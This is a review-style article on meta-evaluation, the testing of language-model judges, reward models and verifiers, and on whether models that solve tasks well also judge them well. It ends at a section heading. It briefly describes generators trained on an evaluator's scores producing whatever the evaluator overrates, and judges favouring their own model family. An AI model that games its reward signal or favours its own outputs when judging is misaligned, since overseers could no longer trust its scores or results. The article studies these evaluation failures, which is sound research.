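# Meta-evaluation: testing the evaluators of language model outputs, and why judging skill differs from solving skill

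## What it means to evaluate an evaluator

Meta-evaluation is the testing of evaluators. In research on language models, an evaluator is any system that assesses a response to a question or instruction, and it is now usually a language model itself. Developers rely on evaluators because human readers are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can mark an essay or a page of advice against an answer key. Anyone who acts on evaluators' judgments needs to know what kinds of mistakes they make and how often they make them.

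*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4 a logic question and two assistants' answers. The question stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, then asked whether it was true, false or uncertain that bananas cost more than both. The correct answer is "true". Both assistants confidently answered "false", and one argued that oranges costing less than bananas contradicts bananas costing more than oranges. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and picked the second as clearer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the question, it answered "true" and explained why.

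The models that wrote the two answers are the generators. GPT-4 acts as evaluator when it compares them and as solver when it answers the question itself. The correct verdict is the one a sound evaluator would return, here that both responses are wrong. A question, its responses and the correct verdict make up one item, and a meta-evaluation dataset is a collection of items. In this example, the prompt asked GPT-4 only which answer was better, so its final letter was a fairly harmless choice between two bad answers. The real error was in its explanation. Whether a test catches such an error depends on the form of verdict it collects.

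### Kinds of evaluator and forms of verdict

The most common evaluator is a prompted judge, which is an ordinary chat model given written instructions. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain itself briefly, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format. Prompted judges are appealing because anyone can change the criteria by editing the prompt, but this also means that two teams who both report "GPT-4 as a judge" may be using quite different evaluators.

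A reward model usually scores a response without giving reasons. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer so that it returns a single score r, and train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. Training adjusts the scores so that 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))) approximates the probability that people prefer response A to response B. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3.2 means little without the score of another response to the same question for comparison.

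A trained verifier can have much the same architecture, but it learns from solutions marked right or wrong, often by checking their final answers against a key. It estimates the probability that a solution is correct. These types overlap, and some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they score. Machine translation has its own trained evaluators. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes two that Google built on its Gemma 3 model, one that predicts a quality score and one that writes out the parts of a translation that contain errors.

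Pointwise judging assesses one response alone, with a mark out of ten or a plain accept or reject. Pairwise judging picks the better of two responses, sometimes with the option of a tie. Comparing every pair among n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so twenty systems need 190. Pointwise judging needs only twenty marks, but Zheng and colleagues warn that such marks can miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

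Step-level judging means finding the first wrong step in a worked solution. In another item from the same paper, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One assistant answered $295. When GPT-4 evaluated that answer, it calculated the three subtotals correctly but wrote 100 + 90 + 90 = 295 and accepted the answer, even though it got $280 when it solved the problem itself. Step-level judging is useful here because an evaluator given this working should identify the addition, on the fourth line, as the first wrong step.

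A written critique describes the fault and may propose a correction. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the range of possible verdicts with one bad translation, "I don't speak Spanish!" for the Italian "Non parliamo italiano". An evaluator can give it a score of 25%, mark the wrong words, or rewrite it as "We don't speak Italian." More detailed verdicts are harder to test because two critics can both be right in different words.

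Any of these evaluators may also receive a reference answer to compare the response with. In one test, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases under the default prompt. The number fell to 3 when the prompt included an answer that GPT-4 had already written without seeing the pair. This is a large drop, though the test covered only 20 cases and one model.

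How much harm an evaluator's mistakes do depends on how it is used. Some teams use evaluators to grade benchmarks, where errors partly average out over many questions. Others have a generator write, say, 64 responses and keep the one the evaluator scores highest. In that case, a single wrong response with an inflated score can beat 63 sound ones. Developers also use the score as a reward in training, which makes the generator produce more of whatever kind of response the evaluator overrates. An evaluator that is good enough for grading benchmarks can therefore be a bad choice for selecting responses or for training.

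### Single verdicts and whole systems

Meta-evaluation measures an evaluator's quality by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) uses the similar term "meta-judge" for something different, a language model that assesses the verdicts of other judges. A meta-judge is itself an evaluator, so it also needs testing.

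Two numbers capture most of an evaluator's performance on accept-or-reject verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the evaluator accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. An evaluator that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. "Positive" here means a correct response, but the convention varies between papers. In the translation task that Lavie and colleagues ran on marking errors, "positive" means an error, so "high recall" means catching mistakes rather than accepting correct responses.

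Agreement can be measured on single verdicts (item level) or on the ranking of whole systems (system level), and an evaluator can do well on one and poorly on the other. If a system answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, the evaluator will on average accept a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR) of its responses, which rearranges to (1 − TNR) + a × (TPR + TNR − 1). As long as the two rates sum to more than 1 and are the same for every system, the better system gets the higher score, even if many single verdicts are wrong. For example, an evaluator with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 gives systems that are right 70% and 60% of the time scores of 59% and 52%, which are too low but in the right order. If the same evaluator accepted 95% of the weaker system's correct responses, that system would score 61% and rank first.

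*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic judges with relatively low agreement with people on individual answers can still rank models almost as people do. The study had nine models answer 400 trivia questions, then compared the verdicts of thirteen automatic judges with human verdicts. One judge was a simple string check that accepts a response if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. Agreement was measured with Scott's π, which corrects for chance and is scaled here to 100. The string check scored 64 and the small model Mistral 7B scored 66, while the best judges reached the high 80s and people about 96. Yet the two weak judges' rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99 and 0.98, on a par with GPT-4 Turbo. A near-perfect correlation is easier to reach with only nine models, some of them far apart in ability.

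The best evaluators of translation show the same split. In the 2025 exercise, evaluators based on large language models were best at picking the better translation system, but on single passages they lost to older reference-based metrics, including one that only counts shared character sequences. Lavie and colleagues call that result surprising and do not claim to have explained it fully. A good system-level score is therefore not enough reason to trust an evaluator's individual verdicts, which are what matter when choosing among samples.

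### From housing projects to MT-Bench

The word "meta-evaluation" comes from programme evaluation, the assessment of public projects. Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, recalls inventing it in a report to the Urban Institute, which had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it could not compare them. His first article on the subject appeared in 1969, the date other writers in the field give for the term. In Scriven's version, a second expert would first ask whether an evaluation had looked at the right thing, then review its data, values, design, analysis and conclusions. To the worry that the meta-evaluator also needs checking, and so on without end, he answered that each level of checking costs much less than the one before. If a programme costs $100,000, the evaluation might cost $10,000 and the meta-evaluation $1,000.

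Language technology researchers adopted a narrower version, in which they compute a metric's scores, collect human ratings of the same texts, and correlate the two. The metric that most needed this test was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued that translation researchers relied on it too heavily, and that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) tested eleven metrics against over 81,000 human judgments, which more than a hundred people produced in 330 hours of work. They also showed annotators a tenth of the items twice to check whether they agreed with themselves. The annotators' separate marks for fluency and for preserved meaning were so closely correlated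 that the distinction looked doubtful.

Summarisation followed the same pattern. SummEval, a 2021 dataset, contains 1,600 summaries of news articles with human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), which reviews this literature, reports that metrics' agreement with human ratings varied substantially across these qualities, and that metrics in general agreed with humans more closely on systems than on sentences.

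These metrics mostly needed a reference text, but there is none for many chatbot tasks, such as writing a travel blog about Hawaii. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. Based on this result, Zheng and colleagues proposed language model judges as a scalable substitute for human preference ratings.

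The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people excludes ties, including any pair on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random guessing gives 33%. GPT-4 still did about as well as people, but at a much less impressive level. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being compared, from 70% for close matches to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, so a different selection of models would have produced a different overall figure. More fundamentally, the votes recorded which answer people preferred, so a judge can match people's tastes very well and still accept wrong answers.

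### What has changed since 2023

The usual test of an evaluator is still whether it agrees with people, and the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) says that the field often treats human preferences as the gold standard. But researchers no longer take high agreement on one test as evidence that a judge is reliable in general. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues compared eleven models with human annotators on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.84 on one instruction-following dataset and −0.24 on a set of safety ratings. Some of the low scores arose because models declined to judge sensitive material, and the human raters of that safety set hardly agreed with one another either. No model was best across all the qualities judged, and the researchers recommend validating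 a judge on each task before using it for that task.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people rated the texts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyzes SummEval, where three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same summaries. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of the rest of the crowd, so they were not answering at random. Bavaresco and colleagues had found that models tended to agree more with non-experts than with experts, but they were comparing across different datasets. Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because it holds the texts fixed, though it covers a single dataset and the experts could see one another's first-round scores before settling on their own.

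The claim that judges match people has also weakened, at least in software engineering. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how closely the human raters agreed, then compares the judge with a held-out human within each group. On three benchmarks, covering code summaries, commit messages and readability, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds that a judge's scores may correlate well with people's overall even when the judge and the people differ on which items are hard to rate. Some datasets, such as JudgeBench, have moved from human preferences to responses that can be checked as right or wrong.

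Testing evaluators costs money and takes expert time, and it has to be repeated for new tasks, whereas problem-solving scores come out with practically every new model. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes how the organisers of that year's machine translation contest chose judges for 30 language pairs. They picked GPT-4.1 and Command A as top-performing multilingual systems, and kept them because their scores agreed with each other and with other automatic metrics. They also called human evaluation indispensable. Many teams won't follow up with human evaluation, and will want to know whether they can skip testing evaluators and use the best solver as the judge.

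## Do better solvers make better evaluators?

A model that answers far more questions correctly than another will probably also be the better evaluator. But most teams choose among a few strong models with similar scores, and those scores are a poor guide to which model judges best. Some models solve well but can hardly judge at all.

### Solving and judging the same questions

JudgeBench is a set of 350 pairs of responses, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares judging with solving by having four models judge the pairs and also answer the underlying questions themselves. The questions cover college-level knowledge, reasoning puzzles, competition maths and programming. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions the model solved and the second is the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

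| Model | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Maths (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

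(The published table has Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths the other way round. That looks like a slip, since 67.86% of 98 questions is not a whole number and 67.86% of 56 is exactly 38.)

In the last column, the four models rank in the same order on both scores, and the correlation is about 0.99. Tan and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to verify solutions is highly correlated with its ability to solve the problem. But four models are very few for such a claim, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from below 0.5 to almost 1.

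A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two scores are equal. In coding, every model judged worse than it solved, by 14 points for GPT-4o, 17 for Llama, 24 for Claude and 38 for Gemini. The models still rank in the same order on both skills, so a rank correlation would be perfect. Llama and Gemini solved 28 and 27 of the 42 coding problems, so a team choosing a code judge by its solving score would consider them interchangeable, but Llama judged 21 pairs correctly and Gemini only 11.

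In maths, by contrast, all four models scored higher at judging than at solving, though Llama did so by only one question. GPT-4o was the best judge despite being the third-best solver. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate.

Some of these differences come from the scoring. A judge had to choose the correct response in both orders of presentation, so a judge that guessed afresh each time would score only about 25%, close to Gemini's 26% in coding. Solvers faced no such rule. But a judge chooses between two responses, one of which is correct, while a solver may face ten answer options. A judge that can't work out the answer but sticks to one guess in both orders will be right half the time. That may be how Gemini judged 49% of the knowledge pairs correctly after solving only 33% of the questions. These scoring differences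 make the gap between a model's two scores hard to interpret on its own, so comparisons between models are safer.

The prompt probably strengthened the correlation too, because it included an instruction for each judge to write its own answer first and then compare the two responses with it. This makes solving part of judging, so a judge that follows the instruction will tend to make mistakes on the questions it would have gotten wrong as a solver. GPT-4o is a special case because it wrote all the responses, and the dataset includes only questions that it answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. Its solving score was therefore likely to be near the middle, whatever its general ability.

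Other JudgeBench results suggest that the weakness in coding came from those four models rather than from the task of judging code. With the same prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 71% overall at its low effort setting and 81% at its high setting. At the high setting, it judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

Training for judging can also separate the two skills, so choosing by solving scores alone can miss good evaluators. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% as a prompted judge. A version that the company Skywork fine-tuned to write critiques scored 53% under the same two-order rule, close to the 57% of the unmodified 405B model. Skywork's reward model, built on the same 8B model, reached 62%, although it scores each response separately and so cannot lose points for inconsistent verdicts when the order changes.

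### Rankings of writers and rankings of judges

Much of what people ask chatbots for has no checkable answer, so "solving" there means writing a response that people like. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, asked whether the models that write the best responses are also the best judges of other models' responses. They rank the same models twice, once by the quality of their writing and once by the accuracy of their verdicts, and call the correlation between the two rankings generation-evaluation consistency. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

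ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The measure concerns a group of models and can be high even if each model is inconsistent with itself, for instance by rejecting an answer that it has just given.

Liu and colleagues ranked fifteen models as writers and as judges, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard for both. The models responded to 500 technical requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 requests from AlpacaEval, which are more open-ended. GPT-4o compared each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and each model's win rate set its rank as a writer. The fifteen models then judged the same pairs, and their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's κ, set their ranks as judges. The rank correlation between writing and judging was 0.971 on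 Arena-Hard, 0.839 on AlpacaEval, and 0.938 on a third set of requests, WildBench.

These figures cover only about half of the pairs. Liu and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, which removed 50.7% of the Arena-Hard items and 58.3% of the AlpacaEval items. With those items included, the correlations fall to 0.793 and 0.743. The filter is reasonable because a verdict that depends on the order is useless as a label. But the pairs it removes are presumably the close ones, which a judge in use also has to handle, so the 0.971 is best read as a result about fairly clear-cut comparisons.

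Using one oracle for both rankings is a more serious problem. A model whose preferences resemble GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o prefers and also judge answers as GPT-4o does. It will rank high on both lists even if people disagree with both models. Liu and colleagues turned the filtered Arena-Hard pairs into a benchmark, AlignEval, with separate labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tested 23 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth as a judge under GPT-4o's labels and first under those of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this self-preference and suggest using several oracles.

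The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare anonymous models' responses, so neither GPT-4o nor Claude controls the ranking. AlignEval's judging scores correlate with that ranking at 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's. This is good evidence that models whose writing people like also tend to judge well, since the scores don't depend on the 23 models' own writing. It is weaker evidence of a special connection between the two skills, because a test that involves no judging correlates with the human ranking even more strongly, at 0.919. That test is IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys instructions about things like format.

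Liu and colleagues also concede that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by fine-tuning it as a judge, without making its responses much better. The high correlation therefore applies to models with ordinary general-purpose training, and it could disappear once developers start training for one of the two skills.

### How a wide spread of models raises the correlation

Larger models trained on more and higher-quality data tend to do better at almost everything. If general ability raises both solving and judging scores, the two will correlate across models even if neither skill helps the other. The strength of the correlation then depends on which models the researchers include.

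Suppose that a model's solving score is g + s and its judging score is g + j. Here g is general ability, while s and j are separate talents for solving and judging, independent of g and of each other and with equal variance. The correlation across models is then

Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(s)).

If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and each separate talent has one of 5, the correlation is 225/250, or 0.90. Among only the strongest models, where the standard deviation of general ability is 4 points, the correlation drops to 16/41, or 0.39, even though no model's abilities have changed.

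The AlignEval results follow this pattern closely. Liu and colleagues' published scores give a rank correlation of 0.89 across all 23 models between the quality of a model's Arena-Hard responses and its accuracy as a judge, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. Among the eleven models that people rank highest, the correlation is 0.37. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but this smaller group is much closer to what a team choosing among leading models faces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranks second of the eleven as a writer and ninth as a judge.

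Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, found a similar drop with a different measure. They had 24 models judge pairs of responses from other systems and recorded how consistently each judge favoured the same system in a given match-up. Consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judges' own Elo scores, ratings computed from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.74 within the weak group of judges, 0.76 within the middle group and 0.12 within the strong group. These groups are small, and consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy because a judge can be consistently wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that their measure can't tell the best models apart.

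Training experiments can show what happens when a developer improves one skill directly, which correlations between existing models can't. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained some models only to produce solutions and others to check their own solutions as well, then had them all judge solutions written by a different model. Training only in producing solutions improved judging little overall and sometimes made it worse, while the models that had also practised checking became strong verifiers. General ability therefore seems to account for much of the correlation across models, and extra practice at solving doesn't reliably improve judging.

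### Maths models that could not grade

The most extreme cases of good solvers that judge badly come from an older dataset, *MR-GSM8K*. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which leading models had become hard to tell apart. They left some problems unchanged, asked for a computer program as the solution to others, and reversed the rest by hiding one of the numbers and supplying the final answer. A small maths model, MetaMath-7B, wrote step-by-step solutions, with settings meant to make about half of them wrong.

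Trained annotators marked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step first went wrong and why. A solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as incorrect. Two annotators labelled every item, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. The dataset has 1,428 correct and 1,571 incorrect solutions. The models under test had to do the same three tasks as the annotators.

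The overall result, called the MR-Score, is a weighted sum:

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy.

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the model's right-or-wrong verdicts and the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses or accepts everything. Step accuracy is the share of incorrect solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and reason accuracy is the share in which it also explains the error correctly.

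GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.5, DeepSeek-v2 29.8 and Claude 3 Sonnet 23.5, although the last two had come close to GPT-4 on GSM8K itself. Part of this gap comes from the scoring formula, because Zeng and colleagues chose its weights to spread the models apart. On right-or-wrong verdicts alone, the average of the true positive and true negative rates is 81% for GPT-4 Turbo, 74% for DeepSeek-v2 and 62% for Claude 3 Sonnet. By this measure, DeepSeek is 7 points behind GPT-4 Turbo instead of 21. Claude is still 19 points behind because it rejected almost two-thirds of the correct solutions.

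GSM8K had become too easy to separate these models, so their similar scores don't show that they were equally good at maths and differed only in grading. A harder test might have shown differences in solving too. But many teams have only a saturated solving score like this one when they pick a judge.

The specialised maths models did far worse. The table compares four of them with two general models, and its percentages come from the test with no worked examples in the prompt.

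| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | First wrong step found | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-70B | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| WizardMath 7B | 99.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MAmmoTH-70B | 88.0 | 23.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 77.3 | 52.3 | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 | 89.8 | 25.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 50.5 |

The specialists may have scored badly because they couldn't follow the instructions, in which case their scores wouldn't show whether they could recognise a wrong solution. The prompt asked for a review of each step, a one-word judgement, a step number and an analysis, all under fixed headings. MetaMath-70B almost certainly had this problem. Guessing would give about 50% on both rates, but both of its rates were near zero, which suggests that it hardly ever returned a usable verdict.

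Judging by its row in the table, WizardMath seems to approve almost every solution, but both of its rates fell below 7% when Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt. They report that specialist models went back to answering the question instead of grading the solution.

DeepSeek-Math 7B did return usable verdicts, and they were no worse than those of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much more general model (MCC of 30.4 against 30.0). Its MR-Score is half of Claude's because it rarely found the first wrong step. So at least one specialist had some ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the zeros at the top of the table are poor evidence that maths training destroys that ability.

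Format doesn't explain everything, though. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the GSM8K training problems and about 9,000 graded solutions in the required format. GPT-4 had inserted the errors in the incorrect solutions. The model learned the format and had practised the problems, but it still accepted only 32% of correct solutions and rejected 73% of incorrect ones, barely better than guessing, and its MR-Score was 10.5. The errors GPT-4 inserted may have differed from the ones MetaMath-7B made naturally, so better training data might have helped more.

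A model that can't return a verdict is useless as an evaluator, whatever the reason. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion about newer models and recommends using specialised models as judges only within their speciality.

### Safe models and safety judges

In safety work, the counterpart of solving a task is responding safely. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reliably respond safely are also good at recognising unsafe material. They measured the safety of up to ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on two internal benchmarks, then compared it with how well the models judged safety on three other datasets.

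One of those datasets has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Another, NovelPrompts, has 194 English prompts that use slang or mention events from after July 2024. In both, the judge decides whether a prompt is unsafe under a written policy. The third is a sample of 1,000 items from the public Sorry-Bench, where the judge decides whether a response complied with an unsafe request.

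No single ability consistently predicted judging skill across the three. The small open model GPT-oss-20b behaved safely but judged safety badly on NovelPrompts, while Llama 3.1 70B behaved unsafely but judged safety well on Sorry-Bench. A difference in standards probably doesn't explain the GPT-oss-20b result, because the internal safety benchmarks used the same definition of safety and the same expert annotators as NovelPrompts.

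General and multilingual knowledge predicted judging skill somewhat better, with average correlations of 0.62 on the multilingual prompts and 0.68 on NovelPrompts. Squaring these correlations suggests that knowledge would account for 38% and 46% of the variation in judging. With only ten models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.62 runs from about zero to 0.9. The models also range from the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2, and a spread this wide inflates correlations. Even so, Tiny Aya had the best score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of the Korean safety prompts. Scores for following instructions had no significant correlation with judging on any of the three datasets.

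Other experiments in the study help explain why knowledge is not enough. Judges were about equally accurate with and without the safety policy in the prompt, which suggests that they were relying on a notion of safety from their training. Alloula and colleagues then altered the policy, for example by declaring all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the altered policies, but they changed about 5% on average. When the researchers presented the same rules as a sorting task with categories "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The models could therefore apply the rules much more often than their safety verdicts suggested. Judging requires applying someone else's standard, and a test of knowledge doesn't measure that skill.

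When a judge lacks knowledge, the user can sometimes supply it. A short explanation of the unfamiliar slang or event raised the judges' F1 score on NovelPrompts by 0.06 on average. (F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that a judge flags with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe.) With these explanations, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

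The best judge also changed from task to task. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst on the multilingual prompts but had the highest F1 score on NovelPrompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first in Korean but seventh in Japanese. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the same instability on a larger scale, with some of its 21 judge models moving up to 14 places between judging benchmarks. When two judging tasks rank the same models very differently, no single ranking by solving skill can match both.

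### Evidence from current models

Recent studies of mathematical proofs test judges on problems that leading models solve much better than small ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as judges of Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

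The stronger models were better judges by only about 11 points. Nearly all of the difference came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13 points more often on average. They were hardly more likely to reject correct proofs. The smaller models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict in all three runs up to 25 percentage points less often.

The prompt mattered more than the model. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to find a set of prompts that made up for the small models' typical mistakes. Their final method calls the judge twelve times per proof and accepts the proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. The frontier models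 did not get the same twelve calls, so they might have pulled ahead again with them. Still, the improvement shows that a good part of a small model's deficit as a judge can come from how people use it.

Two later studies of proof grading seem to disagree about how much a stronger model helps. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), frontier models with extended reasoning agreed with human marks clearly better than smaller graders did, though even the best rarely gave exactly the same mark. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models matched frontier judges at 1–10% of the cost. The results may differ because the second concerns pass-or-fail verdicts, while the first concerns marks on a scale, which require a judge to decide how serious an error is. The ranking of the cheap judges also changed between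 samples and benchmarks, so a team would still need to test the one it wants to use.

Solving and judging skill can also differ on writing tasks. *The Metanym Game* (2026) scores models both on what they write and on how consistently they evaluate, with Claude Opus 4.5 fixed at 7 on both scales. For beauty, GPT-4.1 mini scored 4.8 as a writer and 6.3 as an evaluator, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.8 and 6.8. These scores suggest that a mediocre writer can be a fairly consistent evaluator, though they don't measure whether its judgments are accurate.

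Solving ability should matter least when the judge already has the answer. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, compared Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges of the same responses, giving each model the reference answers. The models agreed with one another on 95–97% of the verdicts, and changing the judge moved no solver's score by more than 1.6 points. The researchers concluded that judge quality had levelled off at Opus 4.8 and kept it as their main judge. The three models may still share errors that their agreement hides, and the result covers only strong models. Still, where reliable reference answers exist, there seems to be little reason to pay for the newest solver as a judge.

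All these comparisons give each model one overall solving score and one overall judging score, so they can't show whether a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) provides evidence that this often happens. In that study, two models located the first wrong step much more often in problems they had solved themselves.

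## Does a model judge correctly the questions it can answer?

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 questions and returns the correct verdict on 80 of the 100 items built from them. With these same overall scores, the question-by-question correlation between solving and judging can differ. If the 20 wrong verdicts fall on the 20 questions the model failed to solve, the correlation is 1. If 16 fall on solved questions and 4 on unsolved ones, the model judges 80% correctly in both groups, and the correlation is 0.

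If three models solve 60, 80 and 95 questions, and each judges as many correctly as it solves, solving and judging correlate perfectly across models, even if each model's wrong verdicts are unrelated to which questions it failed. A strong correlation across models, like the one on JudgeBench, can therefore coexist with a weak one within each model. The correlation within a model matters to anyone who builds a test of evaluators, because if models misjudged only the questions they couldn't solve, the test would measure little beyond solving.

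### Why the response's own correctness matters

In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each attempted 800 problems from ProcessBench, a dataset in which people marked the first wrong step in worked solutions. In a separate task, the models had to find the first wrong step in a worked solution or declare the solution correct. On grade-school problems, GPT-4 gave the correct verdict for 48.6% of the problems it had solved and 6.6% of those it had failed. Across both models and two sets of problems, the gap in judging accuracy between solved and failed problems ranged from 34 to 46 percentage points.

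This doesn't yet show that solving a problem helps a model judge it. The judge and the generator will probably both solve an easy problem, and a judge that approves almost everything will then be right. The models in this study approved many solutions. They recognised 73–97% of the correct ones but found the first wrong step in only 5–10% of the flawed ones.

That second figure may partly reflect how the steps are numbered. The labels start from zero, and in one published example GPT-4 described the mistake the annotators had marked but called it step 3 instead of step 2. GPT-5's solving score of 30.5% on the harder MATH problems also looks far too low for that model, so the answer check may have rejected correct answers. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain, and correct and incorrect responses need to be considered separately.

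In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had three models answer 905 trivia questions and then judge other models' answers without a reference answer. According to their published counts, on questions the evaluator had itself answered correctly, GPT-4 rejected 80% of wrong answers, GPT-3.5 rejected 32% and Google's PaLM 2 rejected 16%.

The evaluators also often accepted correct answers to questions they had failed. Oh and colleagues worry that such verdicts aren't based on the model's knowledge. That worry is justified for PaLM 2, which accepted 89% of these correct answers but also 84% of wrong answers to questions it had solved. GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 correct answers to questions it had failed, and it usually rejected wrong answers to questions it had solved. Its verdicts are better evidence that a model can recognise an answer it couldn't produce, though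 45 cases is a small sample.

### Removing the effect of the response

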